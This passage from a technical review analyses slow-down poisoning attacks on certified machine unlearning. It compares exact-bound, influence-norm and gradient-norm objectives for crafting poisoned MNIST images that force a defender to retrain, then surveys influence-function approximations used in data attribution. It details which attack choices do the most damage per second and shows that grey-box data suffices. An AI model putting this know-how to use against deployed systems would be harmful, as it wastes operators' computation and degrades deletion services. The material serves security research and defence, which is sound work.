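The peak's position depends on the penalty, so the influence norm's accuracy should too. When s² is above a/(3c), the exact score and the influence norm both fall as s rises, so they rank directions in the same order. Below that point, the exact score rises with s while the influence norm falls, so the order is reversed. Weaker regularisation lowers a and moves the peak towards zero, leaving fewer directions below it.

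With λ = 0.0001, the exact scores for the three directions become 0.83, 0.31 and 0.0006, and the influence norm now ranks all three correctly. With λ = 0.01, the scores are 0.00010, 0.00054 and 0.00034, so the first direction now has the lowest exact score, but the influence norm still ranks it highest. These scores all use c = 0.1. In practice, weaker regularisation tends to make a model more confident, which lowers c and moves the peak partly back. Marchant and colleagues ran the exact objective only at λ = 0.001, so their experiments don't show whether the influence norm does better with weaker regularisation.

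### The gradient norm also leaves out the curvature

The gradient norm introduces a second distortion, the ratio ‖v‖/‖g‖, where g is the gradient on the poisoned data. This ratio is the distance the weights move per unit of gradient. It is largest in the direction with the least curvature and smallest in the direction with the most. The ratio between those extremes is the Hessian's condition number, the largest curvature divided by the smallest. An attacker who maximises the gradient norm therefore always achieves an influence norm of at least the best possible value divided by the condition number.

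For logistic regression with inputs of length at most 1, the data add at most n/4 to the curvature in any direction, and the penalty adds λn. The condition number is therefore at most

1 + 1/(4λ)

At the default λ of 0.001, this limit is 251. It is 26 at λ = 0.01 and about 25,000 at λ = 0.00001. These are worst cases. In the three-direction example, the gradient norms are equal at both λ = 0.001 and λ = 0.01, but the influence norms differ by a factor of about 31 at the first value and only 4 at the second.

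So stronger regularisation should make the gradient norm a better substitute for the influence norm. Nobody has tested this prediction in a slow-down attack, and Marchant and colleagues ran the gradient norm only at λ = 0.001. As the penalty grows, the curvature becomes nearly equal in all directions and the two substitutes agree, but both still leave out r. With a very strong penalty, the exact score for a gradient of fixed length is almost proportional to s, which neither substitute includes. An experiment that varied λ would therefore need to include all three objectives. If it compared only the two substitutes, they could appear to improve together while both moved further from the exact ranking.

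### Why the gradient norm saturates

For a single poisoned image, the gradient norm turns out to measure something very simple. Guo and colleagues give the gradient of the logistic loss as

(p − 1) y x

where p is the probability that the model assigns to the example's own label. Every input x has length 1 after scaling, and y is either +1 or −1, so the length of this gradient is

1 − p

apart from the example's share of the penalty. The gradient norm of one image depends only on how badly the model misclassifies it. Two images with the same p have the same gradient norm, even if deleting one would move the weights much further than deleting the other.

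The same quantity, 1 − p, also appears in the other two objectives. If the model stays fixed and the penalty's share is ignored, they become

influence norm = (1 − p) ‖H⁻¹x‖

exact score = (1 − p)² ‖H⁻¹x‖ ‖XH⁻¹x‖

The gradient norm can be of some use to an attacker. A genuine image that the model classifies correctly with 95% confidence has a gradient norm of 0.05. If small changes to its pixels lower the probability of the true label to 10%, the gradient norm rises 18-fold to 0.9. If the other factors stay about the same, the influence norm also rises 18-fold and the exact score rises 324-fold. In this range, making the image look like the wrong digit increases all three objectives.

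Lowering p from 10% to 1% raises the gradient norm by only a tenth, and lowering it further adds at most about another hundredth. Yet the attacker may still be able to raise the exact score considerably by choosing which pixels to change. In the three-direction example, the exact score varies by a factor of 57 between directions while the gradient norm stays the same. The influence norm partly accounts for direction through ‖H⁻¹x‖, so it can still guide the search among images that the model already misclassifies badly.

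Saturation makes the proposed steps uninformative, although they don't get shorter, because the search rescales the slope in each round. With the model fixed, the slope of one image's gradient norm always points towards a lower score for its true label, so the attacker keeps using the limited pixel changes to lower that score. Some of those changes might have raised β more by moving the image towards a direction with a better balance of data and curvature.

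With several poisoned images, the gradient norm is the length of their summed gradient, so it no longer depends only on the probabilities. This may make the problem worse. Pixel brightness is never negative, so the gradients of images with the same label tend to reinforce each other where the digits overlap. Clean digits are likely to be bright in the same regions, which makes the curvature there high. The gradient norm includes this shared part in full, whereas the influence norm discounts it because the clean data keep the corresponding weights from moving much.

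### How loose the bounds are in practice

On the MNIST task of telling 3s from 8s, Guo and colleagues found that the worst-case bound was orders of magnitude above the data-dependent bound, which was itself far above the true residual. They deleted images one at a time and in batches of ten, and the accumulated data-dependent bounds grew roughly linearly in both cases.

The gap between the two bounds doesn't measure how poor the influence norm is. The worst-case bound doesn't depend on the data, so it can't rank candidates. The influence norm comes from an earlier line of the same proof, which still contains the actual step length, and Guo and colleagues didn't plot the bound at that stage.

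In *Minimax Gaussian Mechanisms for Continual Machine Unlearning*, Kuang and Xia (2026) found the same order of tightness in a related scheme. They deleted 32 examples, one by one, from logistic regression models trained on 10,000 synthetic examples, and repeated this 100 times. One of their bounds uses only the number of deleted examples, while the other also uses the gradients and Hessians of those examples. The second was tighter, but both remained above the actual error. They measured the distance between the updated and retrained weights, not the gradient residual, and their models had only four features. We can therefore infer little about the size of the gap for a model with 784 weights, but the results show that using information about the deleted examples can tighten a bound.

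Oddly shaped 3s and 8s have the largest influence norms, which is some evidence on ranking. The formula for a single image suggests two reasons. A model is more likely to misclassify an oddly shaped digit, which raises 1 − p, and such a digit is more likely to have bright pixels where other digits are dark, which raises ‖H⁻¹x‖. Guo and colleagues said that the step length governs the data-dependent bound, but they did not report whether sorting by the full bound would produce the same order. If some of these digits rank high because of pixels that almost no other image uses, the full bound would rank them lower.

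The gap between the data-dependent bound and the true residual doesn't hinder the attacker, because β sums the bound, not the residual. If the true residual were only a hundredth of the bound, retraining would still start when β passed 2.28, even though the actual error would be at most about 0.023.

The distinction between scale and order also applies to improvements in the defender's bound. Correcting the constants in the proof, as described earlier, would divide every addition to β by about 5.2. If each poisoned example had added 0.3, retraining would come at the fortieth deletion instead of the eighth. The order of the candidates would stay the same, so the attacker could use the same poison but would need more of it. An improvement that followed the true residual more closely in some directions than in others could change the order. Poison crafted against the old bound might then no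 longer be the best, and the attacker would have to update the exact objective to match the defender's new formula.

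## Experiments that compared the objectives

Marchant and colleagues ran what appear to be the only published experiments comparing the three objectives. They tested six attacks, using each objective both with a model retrained for every candidate and with the fixed-model shortcut. Replacing the exact objective with the influence norm weakened the attack far less than the worst cases in the theory allow, while the gradient norm weakened it more than the influence norm did. The shortcut barely weakened the attacks, and in one case it produced a much stronger attack than retraining did.

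### Six attacks on one classifier

The defender trained a logistic regression classifier to tell 3s from 8s in MNIST, with λ = 0.001 and σ = 10, so the retraining threshold was 2.28. In each trial, Marchant and colleagues picked the attacker's images at random and replaced them with poisoned versions, changing the total brightness of each by at most 39.2. The attacker then requested deletion of the poisoned images one at a time. The researchers counted the requests before the first retraining in a test with 20 poisoned images, and counted every retraining in a longer test with 500.

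All six attacks used the same ten-round search. In each round, the attacker first tried moving every image a distance of 78.4 and then halved that distance until the objective improved enough. Training stopped after 1,000 steps, or earlier if every entry of the gradient fell below one millionth. The results are averages over 100 trials. The experiments ran on a cluster with an Nvidia P100 graphics processor.

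The 20 images were about 0.17% of the roughly 12,000 training images of 3s and 8s. Marchant and colleagues write that poison always made up less than 1% of the training set, and their poster gives the share for 500 images as 0.83%. That is correct for all 60,000 MNIST training images, but the poster's plotted accuracy of about 95% is for the two-digit task. The 500 images are about 4.2% of the 3s and 8s. The fixed-model shortcut relies on poison being scarce, so the longer test was a harder test of it than the stated share suggests.

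### Reaching the first retraining

With ordinary images, the defender handled 132 deletions on average before it had to retrain. Marchant and colleagues report these intervals for the six attacks:

| Objective | Model | Retrain interval | Attack time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact bound | Retrained | 6.96 | 39.2 |
| Exact bound | Fixed | 7.08 | 24.4 |
| Influence norm | Retrained | 7.98 | 29.0 |
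| Influence norm | Fixed | 8.15 | 8.72 |
| Gradient norm | Retrained | 16.34 | 23.1 |
| Gradient norm | Fixed | 19.21 | 3.54 |

The six attacks cut the interval by 85% to 95%, so an attacker who only wants to do some damage could use any of them.

Dividing the threshold by the number of requests needed to pass it gives a rough estimate of how much each deletion added to β. The estimate is 0.017 for an ordinary image. With the model fixed, it is 0.11 for the gradient norm, 0.25 for the influence norm and 0.28 for the exact bound. By this measure, the influence norm achieved about 88% of what the exact bound did, and the gradient norm about 40%. The influence norm can do much worse when the poison's gradient lies almost entirely where clean data are sparse, but that evidently didn't happen here.

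The shortcut lengthened the interval by less than 0.2 requests for the exact bound and the influence norm. It reduced the attack time by 38% for the exact bound, 70% for the influence norm and 85% for the gradient norm. Marchant and colleagues suggest that it had little effect on the interval because there was little poisoned data.

The last row of the table is less reliable than the others. With 20 poisoned images, the interval can't exceed 19 unless the defender deletes all 20 without retraining. The average is 19.21, so this happened in some trials, even though Marchant and colleagues say they used enough poison to avoid it. If the count stopped at 20 in those trials, the average understates the interval that a larger supply of the same poison would have given, but if the count continued with ordinary images, the average overstates it.

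The attack times don't closely follow the operation counts. With the model fixed, the influence norm takes about 30,000 times as many operations per candidate as the gradient norm, but the attack took only 2.5 times as long. A P100 can perform trillions of operations per second, so the influence norm's 500 million operations should take a small fraction of a second. Most of the measured time probably went to work that all the attacks share, such as training the first model, compiling the code and moving images back within the permitted limits.

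With the model fixed, the exact bound took 2.8 times as long to compute as the influence norm, although it needs only about 2% more operations if the attacker computes ‖X‖ once. The gap may be due to recomputing ‖X‖ for every candidate, in which case computing it once could remove much of the gap.

### Five hundred deletions

In the longer test, the attacker crafted 500 poisoned images and the defender deleted all of them, retraining whenever β passed the threshold. With 500 ordinary images, 0.656% of requests triggered retraining, or about three in 500.

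| Objective | Model | Retrain frequency | Attack time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact bound | Retrained | 7.91% | 170.5 |
| Exact bound | Fixed | 8.05% | 22.6 |
| Influence norm | Retrained | 5.07% | 62.4 |
| Influence norm | Fixed | 7.69% | 8.84 |
| Gradient norm | Retrained | 4.74% | 21.8 |
| Gradient norm | Fixed | 4.64% | 3.87 |

With the model fixed, the objectives ranked in the same order as before. The exact bound caused about 40 retrainings, the influence norm 38 and the gradient norm 23. Crafting 500 images took about as long as crafting 20, further evidence that most of the attack time was fixed overhead. Without the shortcut, the exact bound took more than four times as long.

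Individual poisoned images did less damage in the longer test. When the attacker used the influence norm with the shortcut, the defender retrained about once every 13 requests, whereas in the first test it had retrained at about the ninth request. When the attacker used the exact bound with the shortcut, the defender retrained every 12 requests, compared with at the eighth request in the first test.

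Retraining also became more frequent as the deletions went on. Marchant and colleagues explain that the attacker crafted the poison for a model trained on clean data, while the defender started with a model trained on both clean and poisoned data. As the poisoned data was deleted, the defender's model moved closer to the one the attacker used. This would also explain the weaker average effect, because 500 poisoned images shift the starting model more than 20 do. A model trained on 500 poisoned images probably also classifies them better, which makes their gradients smaller.

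The larger amount of poison also slightly lowered the starting model's accuracy, from 95.5% to 94.7%. Marchant and colleagues had found no loss of accuracy with 20 poisoned images.

### When the fuller computation did worse

Retraining the model for every candidate accounts for how the poison changes the model, so the attack should be at least as strong as with the shortcut. In the first test, it was slightly stronger for all three objectives. In the longer test, however, the attack using the influence norm was much weaker with retraining than with the shortcut. It forced the model to be retrained on 5.07% of requests instead of 7.69%, or 13 fewer times in 500 requests.

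A gap this large is unlikely to be due to chance. Marchant and colleagues give no error bars. If the number of retrainings varied between trials as much as a Poisson count, the usual model for independent random events, an average of 38 over 100 trials would have a standard error of about 0.6. The gap of 13 would then be about 16 times the standard error of the difference. For the exact bound and the gradient norm, the effect of the shortcut was less than one standard error, so chance could explain those two gaps.

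Marchant and colleagues don't comment on the reversal. They write that the long-run results show similar trends to the first test, but that isn't true of this comparison.

Their account of why retraining speeds up offers a partial explanation. Poison crafted with the fuller computation suits a model trained on all 500 poisoned images, but the defender has that model only at the start. The shortcut uses the clean model, which the defender's model approaches as the deletions continue. Neither matches the defender's model throughout the run, so the fuller computation won't necessarily give the stronger attack. But the same mismatch applies to the exact bound, which lost almost nothing, so the mismatch can't fully explain the result.

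Two further explanations are conjecture:

- *The objective may be at fault.* Once the attacker counts the effect of poison on training, the search can raise the influence norm by using all 500 images to change the model as a group. The objective counts this joint effect in full, but deleting the images one at a time may realise little of it. The exact bound shares this bias, although it also includes the clean data's scores, which might steer the search away from such solutions.
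- *The search may be at fault.* When every change to the poison also changes the model, ten rounds may be too few, or the search may settle on a poor local optimum.

Computing the influence norm of both sets of poison on the model trained with each set would distinguish these two explanations. If the fuller computation reached a higher influence norm but caused fewer retrainings, the objective would be a poor predictor of the damage, whereas a lower norm would mean that the search had failed to maximize the objective. Marchant and colleagues report only the retrainings, not the values of the objectives.

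### Retrainings gained per second

The table below uses the long-run results to compare how many extra retrainings each attack caused per second of computation. The first column of figures gives the number of retrainings in 500 requests beyond the 3.3 that ordinary images would cause, and the second gives that number divided by the attack time. The last column lists any attack that was both faster and stronger than the one in that row.

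| Attack | Extra retrainings | Extra retrainings per second | Faster and stronger alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm, fixed | 19.9 | 5.1 | None |
| Influence norm, fixed | 35.2 | 4.0 | None |
| Exact bound, fixed | 37.0 | 1.6 | None |
| Gradient norm, retrained | 20.4 | 0.94 | Influence norm, fixed |
| Influence norm, retrained | 22.1 | 0.35 | Influence norm or exact bound, fixed |
| Exact bound, retrained | 36.3 | 0.21 | Exact bound, fixed |

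On these averages, an attacker never had a reason to retrain the model while crafting. In the first test, the exact bound with retraining did produce the shortest interval, but that interval was only 0.12 requests shorter than the shortcut's and took 15 more seconds of computation.

The gradient norm has the highest average number of retrainings per second, but that average doesn't measure what the attacker gains by switching to a better objective. Switching from the gradient norm to the influence norm took 5 more seconds and added about 15 retrainings, or 3.1 per second. Switching from the influence norm to the exact bound took another 13.8 seconds and added 1.8 retrainings, or one for every 7.6 seconds. With the same allowance for chance as before, those 1.8 retrainings are about two standard errors, so the exact bound's long-run advantage is uncertain.

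The best attack depends on whether the attacker is short of poisoned images or computation. If images are scarce, because each one needs a plausible account behind it, getting the most from each is worth 14 more seconds, so the exact bound is the better choice if its small advantage is real. If images are plentiful and computation is scarce, the gradient norm is better because it gives the most retrainings per second. Marchant and colleagues chose the influence norm with the shortcut as their default, calling it a reasonable trade-off between attack time and the quality of the poison. In their experiments, though, the attacks were so fast that saving time mattered little.

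The attacker's computation should also be compared with the retraining it causes. Guo and colleagues had measured 15.6 seconds to train on this task, but training was much faster in the attack experiments. The gradient norm attack without the shortcut trained at least ten models in 21.8 seconds, so one training took at most about 2.2 seconds, assuming that each began from scratch. At that speed, the most thorough attack, which used the exact bound without the shortcut, caused 36 extra retrainings that took at most 79 seconds in total. The attack itself took 170.5 seconds, more than twice as long. The attack that used the influence norm with the shortcut took 8.84 seconds and caused up to 77 seconds of retraining.

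### Results for the influence norm alone

Marchant and colleagues also varied the defender's settings, the size of the changes to the images, the dataset and the attacker's knowledge. They used the influence norm with the shortcut in all these experiments, so the results show how widely that attack works, but not whether it would compare in the same way with the exact bound or the gradient norm under these conditions.

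The table gives the results for 3s and 8s at eight settings of the noise and the penalty on large weights. In each cell, the first figure is for ordinary images and the second is for poison.

| σ | λ | Retrain interval | Retrain frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00001 | 3.58 → 0.07 | 21.7% → 27.4% |
| 1 | 0.0001 | 5.80 → 0 | 16.3% → 37.8% |
| 1 | 0.001 | 16.4 → 0.22 | 5.65% → 53.6% |
| 1 | 0.01 | 188 → 48.4 | 0.404% → 1.88% |
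| 10 | 0.00001 | 0 → 0 | 100% → 100% |
| 10 | 0.0001 | 9.32 → 0.27 | 9.67% → 26.8% |
| 10 | 0.001 | 132 → 8.15 | 0.656% → 7.69% |
| 10 | 0.01 | 1,640 → 512 | 0% → 0.132% |

At several settings, the first poisoned request almost always triggered retraining. Poisoning increased the frequency of retraining most, in relative terms, where fast deletion had been working well. At λ = 0.001, for instance, it raised the frequency about ninefold with σ = 1 and twelvefold with σ = 10. At λ = 0.01 and σ = 10, the attacker needed more than 500 of the experiment's 600 poisoned images (about 5% of the training set) to force a single retraining. Strong regularisation therefore weakens the attack considerably, but it also somewhat reduces accuracy.

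With σ = 10 and the weakest penalty, the defender retrained at every request even without an attack. A penalty this weak lets the noise move the weights by around 83 in directions with almost no data. The resulting changes to the model and its curvature probably outweigh the higher threshold that comes with more noise.

Requests to delete poisoned images again triggered retraining less often when the training set contained more such images. At σ = 1 and λ = 0.0001, with one poisoned image in the training set, the request to delete it triggered retraining in every trial. In the longer test, with 500 poisoned images, 38% of requests did.

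Limiting the total change in brightness to 3.9 per image gave an interval of 72.3, compared with 8.15 at the usual limit of 39.2. With a limit of 392 the interval was 3.42, and with no limit beyond valid pixel values it was 3.54, although the images no longer looked like digits. Removing a limit can't make the best available poison worse, so the slight rise must come from chance, the imperfect search or the mismatch between the objective and the number of retrainings.

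Marchant and colleagues also tried limiting the change to each pixel. A limit of 0.05 on each of 784 pixels allows the same total change, 39.2, but spreads it evenly over the image. The interval was then 82.2, about ten times as long as when the attacker could concentrate the change on a few pixels. They suggest that concentrated changes better exploit the model's sensitivity to individual pixels. This fits the formula for the influence norm, which is larger when pixels that are dark in clean images are brightened.

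The attack also worked on all ten MNIST digits, on Fashion-MNIST (small images of clothing) and on smartphone motion data labelled with one of six activities. For tasks with more than two classes, the defender trained a separate classifier to distinguish each class from the rest.

| Dataset | Retrain interval | Retrain frequency |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 3s and 8s | 132 → 8.15 | 0.656% → 7.69% |
| MNIST, all digits | 71.6 → 18.5 | 1.27% → 4.43% |
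| Fashion-MNIST | 119 → 38.9 | 0.778% → 2.18% |
| Smartphone motion | 42.2 → 8.95 | 2.37% → 9.37% |

Marchant and colleagues compared the objectives only on the dataset of 3s and 8s, where the attack had its largest relative effect. They suggest that larger datasets make a model less sensitive to single examples, and note that brightness varies more widely across the whole image in Fashion-MNIST, which may leave fewer pixels for the attacker to exploit. If so, the clean data in Fashion-MNIST would constrain the weights more evenly, and the gap between the influence norm and the exact bound might be smaller than on digits, but nobody has tested this.

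A grey-box attacker, who crafted the poison using MNIST's separate test images instead of the defender's training data, did about as well as an attacker who knew the training data. For 3s and 8s, the interval was 7.88 for the grey-box attacker and 8.15 for the attacker who knew the training data. For all ten digits, the intervals were 19.0 and 18.5, respectively.

This result weakens the case for using the influence norm to save computation, because that case depends on the size of the defender's dataset. The test set has only about 2,000 images of 3s and 8s, a sixth as many as the training set, yet it was enough to craft equally good poison. If a sample works as well for the exact bound, the attacker can use that bound without processing all the defender's data. The grey-box tests covered only the influence norm, although it would have been easy to test the exact bound too.

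### What the comparison did not test

The choice between objectives matters most when the exact one takes too long to compute. That never happened in these experiments, so an attacker working at this scale doesn't need a substitute. Without the shortcut, the exact bound took 39.2 seconds to compute for 20 images and less than three minutes for 500. With the shortcut, it took less than 25 seconds in both tests.

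The influence norm may not be the right substitute at a larger scale either. Both it and the exact bound require a Hessian solve, which takes on the order of a trillion operations with 10,000 features. When examples vastly outnumber features, the influence norm saves a lot of computation, but the grey-box results suggest that sampling could help there too.

The comparison also gave every objective ten rounds rather than equal time. The exact bound took 24.4 seconds with the model fixed, long enough to run the whole attack almost seven times using the gradient norm. More rounds or several starting points might have narrowed the gap. But they might not have helped, because the gradient norm of a single image stops rising once the model misclassifies it badly.

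The experiments also lack a comparison with poison that takes almost no computation, such as the oddly shaped genuine digits that need the longest Newton steps. The baseline of 132 comes from randomly chosen images. Without a test on deliberately chosen outliers, it is impossible to say how much of the attack's effect requires optimisation.

The results come from one pair of digits, one setting of λ and σ, and one limit on the changes, and they have no error bars. The missing error bars matter little for the gap between the gradient norm and the other two objectives, which was large in both tests when the model was fixed. They matter more for the gap between the exact bound and the influence norm, which was about one request in the first test and fewer than two retrainings in the second.

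### Replications and extensions

No one appears to have published a replication of this comparison, or an extension to other data, models or objectives, by December 2026. Later work mostly describes the attack. The survey *Machine Unlearning* (2024) calls it the first poisoning attack on the efficiency of unlearning. Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Machine Unlearning*, include it among attacks that damage a model or make it less useful. *Releasing Malevolence from Benevolence* (2024), which proposes a different attack on unlearning, lists it when comparing what various attackers need to know.

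Repeating the comparison would take little computation. Marchant and colleagues published their code, and the attack times for one trial of all twelve combinations in the two tests add up to about 418 seconds. Crafting the poison for 100 trials would take less than 12 hours on the same hardware, plus the time for the defender's deletions and retraining.

The closest thing to an independent check is a test without an attacker, reported in *Forgetting by Rewriting* (Bhattacharjee, Farazi and colleagues, 2026). The scheme of Guo and colleagues handled 1,000 ordinary removals without retraining, and its accumulated bound reached at most 81% of the limit. This confirms that the scheme can work well on ordinary requests, but by the end an attacker would have needed to add only about a fifth of the limit to force a retraining. In these tests, the scheme was 6.4 times as fast as retraining. Even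 an attack that triggered retraining at every request could do little more than remove that advantage.

*ERASER* (2023) describes an attack that wastes a server's computation without crafted data. The server splits the training set into shards, trains a separate model on each and combines their predictions by vote. To save computation, it can postpone retraining a model until the pending deletions might change a prediction, then handle several deletions together. The attackers, who are data owners, coordinate their deletion requests so that consecutive ones fall in different shards, which leaves few that the server can combine.

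In the experiments, the attack pushed the number of retrainings close to the maximum of one per request. It could do only modest damage, because the variants that postpone retraining already needed 350 to 412 retrainings for 500 ordinary requests on one of the datasets. The attacker does not compute an objective, exact or approximate, and only needs to know which shard holds which example. The server can hide this by assigning examples to shards at random.

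## How well influence and gradient scores measure an example's effect

The classifiers in the slow-down experiments had 784 weights, so forming the Hessian and solving a system in it took very little time. A deep network with 10 million weights, small by current standards, has a Hessian with 100 trillion entries, or 400 terabytes at four bytes each. An attacker could not realistically store this matrix, let alone invert it, so even the influence norm would need a substitute. Nobody appears to have tested such substitutes in a slow-down attack. The closest evidence comes from training-data attribution, which tries to trace a model's outputs to particular training examples. Researchers there have compared scores that take little compute with the results of retraining.

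An attribution score estimates how much some quantity, usually the loss on a chosen test example, would change if a given example were missing from the training data. The influence-function version is

score = q · H⁻¹g

where g is the training example's loss gradient and q is the gradient of the test quantity. The influence norm is the length of H⁻¹g.

To check such scores, researchers typically draw 100 random halves of the training set, retrain on each half with many random seeds and record the test quantity. They also add up the scores of the examples in each half. The linear datamodelling score (LDS) is the rank correlation between these sums and the recorded results. It is 1 for a perfect ranking and about 0 for a useless one.

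### A ladder of cheaper Hessians

A network's Hessian is the sum of two parts, one from the curvature of the loss in the network's outputs and the other from the curvature of those outputs in the weights. The *Gauss-Newton matrix* keeps only the first part. It never has negative curvature, which makes it safer to invert, and it approaches the full Hessian when the network fits every training example closely.

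The next approximation ignores interactions between layers, which leaves one block of the matrix for each layer. Even a single block can be too large, because a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, so its block has a trillion entries. *K-FAC* (Kronecker-factored approximate curvature) replaces the block with a product of two matrices of a million entries each, one for the layer's inputs and one for the gradients at its outputs. This would be exact if the inputs and gradients were independent. *EK-FAC* keeps K-FAC's directions but remeasures the curvature along each one. The simplest approximation replaces the Hessian with the identity matrix. The attribution score then becomes q · g, the dot product of two gradients, and the influence norm becomes the gradient norm.

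| Approximation | What it leaves out | Effect in two-class logistic regression |
|---|---|---|
| Gauss-Newton | Curvature of the network's outputs | None, because the outputs are linear |
| Block-diagonal Gauss-Newton | Interactions between layers | None, because there is only one layer |
| EK-FAC | Interactions between K-FAC's directions | Curvature is right along each direction, but not between them |
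| K-FAC | Also the measured curvature along each direction | Every example gets the average second derivative |
| No Hessian | All curvature | Only the gradient remains |

The example with three directions used the K-FAC simplification when it assumed the same second derivative, c, for every clean data point.

### What each approximation loses

In *Better Hessians Matter*, Hong, Mlodozeniec and colleagues (2025) tested each step of approximation from the full Hessian to K-FAC. They used 1,617 training images of handwritten digits, each 8 by 8 pixels, and networks small enough that they could compute the full Hessian. For each setting, they retrained the network about 5,000 times, using 50 seeds for each of 100 random halves of the training set. They measured each approximation's error by applying its inverse to the training gradients, multiplying the result by the true Hessian and comparing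 the product with the original gradients.

The full Hessian and the Gauss-Newton matrix gave the best rankings, followed by the block-diagonal form, EK-FAC and K-FAC. The table shows how much each step contributed to the total increase in error and fall in LDS for an eight-layer network after 10, 100 and 1,000 passes through the data. A negative figure means the LDS rose.

| Step | 10 passes: error / LDS loss | 100 passes: error / LDS loss | 1,000 passes: error / LDS loss |
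|---|---|---|---|
| Hessian to Gauss-Newton | 4% / 72% | 3% / 19% | 0% / 5% |
| Gauss-Newton to block-diagonal | 7% / 13% | 13% / 26% | 8% / 47% |
| Block-diagonal to EK-FAC | 30% / −2% | 27% / 30% | 51% / 9% |
| EK-FAC to K-FAC | 60% / 18% | 58% / 24% | 41% / 39% |

An approximation step's share of the error is a poor guide to its share of the fall in LDS. After 10 passes, the Gauss-Newton step caused only 4% of the error but 72% of the fall in LDS. In their abstract, Hong and colleagues attribute most of both to K-FAC's wrong curvature values. Their figures support this for the error in five of eight settings, but the step from EK-FAC to K-FAC never accounts for more than 46% of the fall in LDS. These percentages are also shares of a total that varies in size. The methods gave similar rankings once training had nearly converged, so a large percentage there may represent only a small fall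 in LDS.

These experiments are less informative about the influence norm. The networks were trained without a penalty on large weights, and to keep the inverses stable, Hong and colleagues discarded every direction whose curvature was below 0.0001. A given gradient produces the longest steps in those directions. The error measure also weights each direction by the size of the gradient along it, without dividing by the curvature. An approximation could therefore score well on this measure and still give a badly wrong step length.

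### Solving for the inverse more accurately

Instead of using a simpler matrix, one can solve the system approximately. The usual method starts with a guess u for H⁻¹q and repeatedly corrects it:

u ← u − α((G + λI)u − q)

Here G is the Gauss-Newton matrix, α is a step size and λ is a damping term. Damping adds the same curvature in every direction, as a penalty on large weights does. The method only multiplies G by vectors, so it never has to form G itself. But it converges slowly in directions with little curvature and can need thousands of rounds.

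Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) sped this up in *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* with ASTRA, a method that starts from the EK-FAC answer and uses EK-FAC to rescale each correction. It needed 200 to 300 rounds. They tested it on two regression datasets, on subsets of three image datasets and on the language model GPT-2, for which they fine-tuned 1,000 models to find the true effects. The LDS was around 0.5 in many settings, and averaging the scores over several trained models often raised it to 0.6. ASTRA helped most with a convolutional network, where the averaged scores reached an LDS of 0.6, compared with 0.25 for EK-FAC.

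Wang and colleagues also show that stopping the solver after J rounds has about the same effect as adding 1/(αJ) to the damping, where α is the step size. On Fashion-MNIST, for example, the best step size for the ordinary solver was 0.1, so stopping after 200 rounds would add about 0.05, roughly ten times their chosen damping of 0.0052. The extra damping mostly affects directions with little curvature. When they removed those directions from the estimates for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, the LDS fell substantially.

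The ordinary solver usually starts from u = q, which is the answer without a Hessian. An attacker who used it to estimate the influence norm and stopped early would therefore get an estimate between the gradient norm and the influence norm. Running more rounds would add more curvature information to the estimate.

### Scores without a Hessian

Hong and colleagues did not test scores that ignore curvature, and other studies disagree about whether these do better or worse than influence functions. Tan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Data Influence with Differential Approximation*, compared several scores for an image classifier trained for 20 passes on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. TracIn, which adds up gradient dot products from several points during training, had an LDS of 0.187. Influence functions and EK-FAC, which use curvature, were almost useless,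 with an LDS of 0.009 and 0.042. But Wang and colleagues' influence scores beat TracIn in most settings.

Neither comparison isolates the effect of the Hessian. In Tan and colleagues' test, TracIn used five saved versions of the model, while influence functions used only the final one and assume that training has converged. Wang and colleagues suggest that influence functions have sometimes performed worse than plain dot products because researchers computed the Hessian's inverse poorly. Wang and colleagues' results are probably the better guide for certified removal, because it does train a convex model to near its minimum.

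Dropping the Hessian can also save only a modest amount of time. When Tan and colleagues scored 12 million image-text pairs using the gradients of one layer, EK-FAC took 4.1 hours. TracIn, which doesn't use the Hessian, took 15.9 hours for five saved models, or about 3.2 hours each. If the model is fixed, a slow-down attacker would need to prepare EK-FAC only once and could reuse it for every candidate.

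### Groups of examples

Poison usually consists of many examples, and their effects may not simply add up. Koh and colleagues tested influence estimates on groups of examples and tried to make the estimates fail. For each dataset they built 1,700 groups containing between 0.25% and 25% of the training examples, many of them made up of examples with similar features or gradients. The estimates still ranked the groups almost correctly. They usually had the right sign but were too small. As with the loose bounds on the gradient residual, an error in size matters to someone choosing between groups only if it changes their order.

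The estimates are too small because the all-data Hessian still contains the group's own curvature, which disappears when the group does. For k identical copies of an example, the Newton estimate of the change in a prediction is larger than the influence estimate by a factor of

1 / (1 − k ℓ″ xᵀH⁻¹x)

This factor is large when few other examples lie in the direction of the copies. It can differ greatly between groups, and Koh and colleagues used this variation to construct synthetic data on which influence ranked groups badly. On real data, stronger regularisation improved the ranking. Influence also ranked naturally occurring groups fairly well, with correlations of 0.77 to 0.86 when each group was the sentences one crowdworker had written for a language dataset.

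*Rescaled Influence Functions* applies the same correction with k = 1 to each example and adds up the results. In tests that removed 0.1% to 5% of the training data, these sums came close to the effects of retraining, while ordinary influence estimates underestimated them. The gap was widest when the model had many features relative to examples, or weak regularisation. With the default settings of the slow-down experiments, the correction for one image is at most about 2%, so it would hardly change the attacker's ranking.

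Adding corrected scores still ignores interactions between examples. *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (2026) points out that the additivity of influence comes from the first-order approximation, not from retraining itself. *Approximations to worst-case data dropping* (2024) explains that errors can build up when a group's joint effect is large but its members' individual effects are small. Near-duplicates are one example, since deleting one changes little while the others remain. Poisoned examples that push the model in a common direction could behave the same way. Each deletion would then leave fewer similar examples to hold the weights in place, so later deletions would require larger weight updates. This may have contributed to the rise in retraining frequency during the test with 500 poisoned images.

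For *adding* examples, the bias reverses, and Koh and colleagues expect influence to overestimate the effect. The fixed-model shortcut also estimates the effect of adding the poison, so its values should be somewhat too high. The shortcut had little effect on the attacks, which suggests that this error rarely changed which poison scored highest.

### Temporal-difference error as a substitute for influence

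Some attackers replace influence with a quantity even simpler than the gradient norm. *Optimal Perturbation Budget Allocation for Data Poisoning in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Qiu, Zhao and Li, 2025) studies agents that learn from a fixed set of recorded experience. A network Q estimates the total future reward of taking an action in a given state. The temporal-difference error, δ, is the gap between this estimate and another that combines the recorded reward with the network's estimate for the next state.

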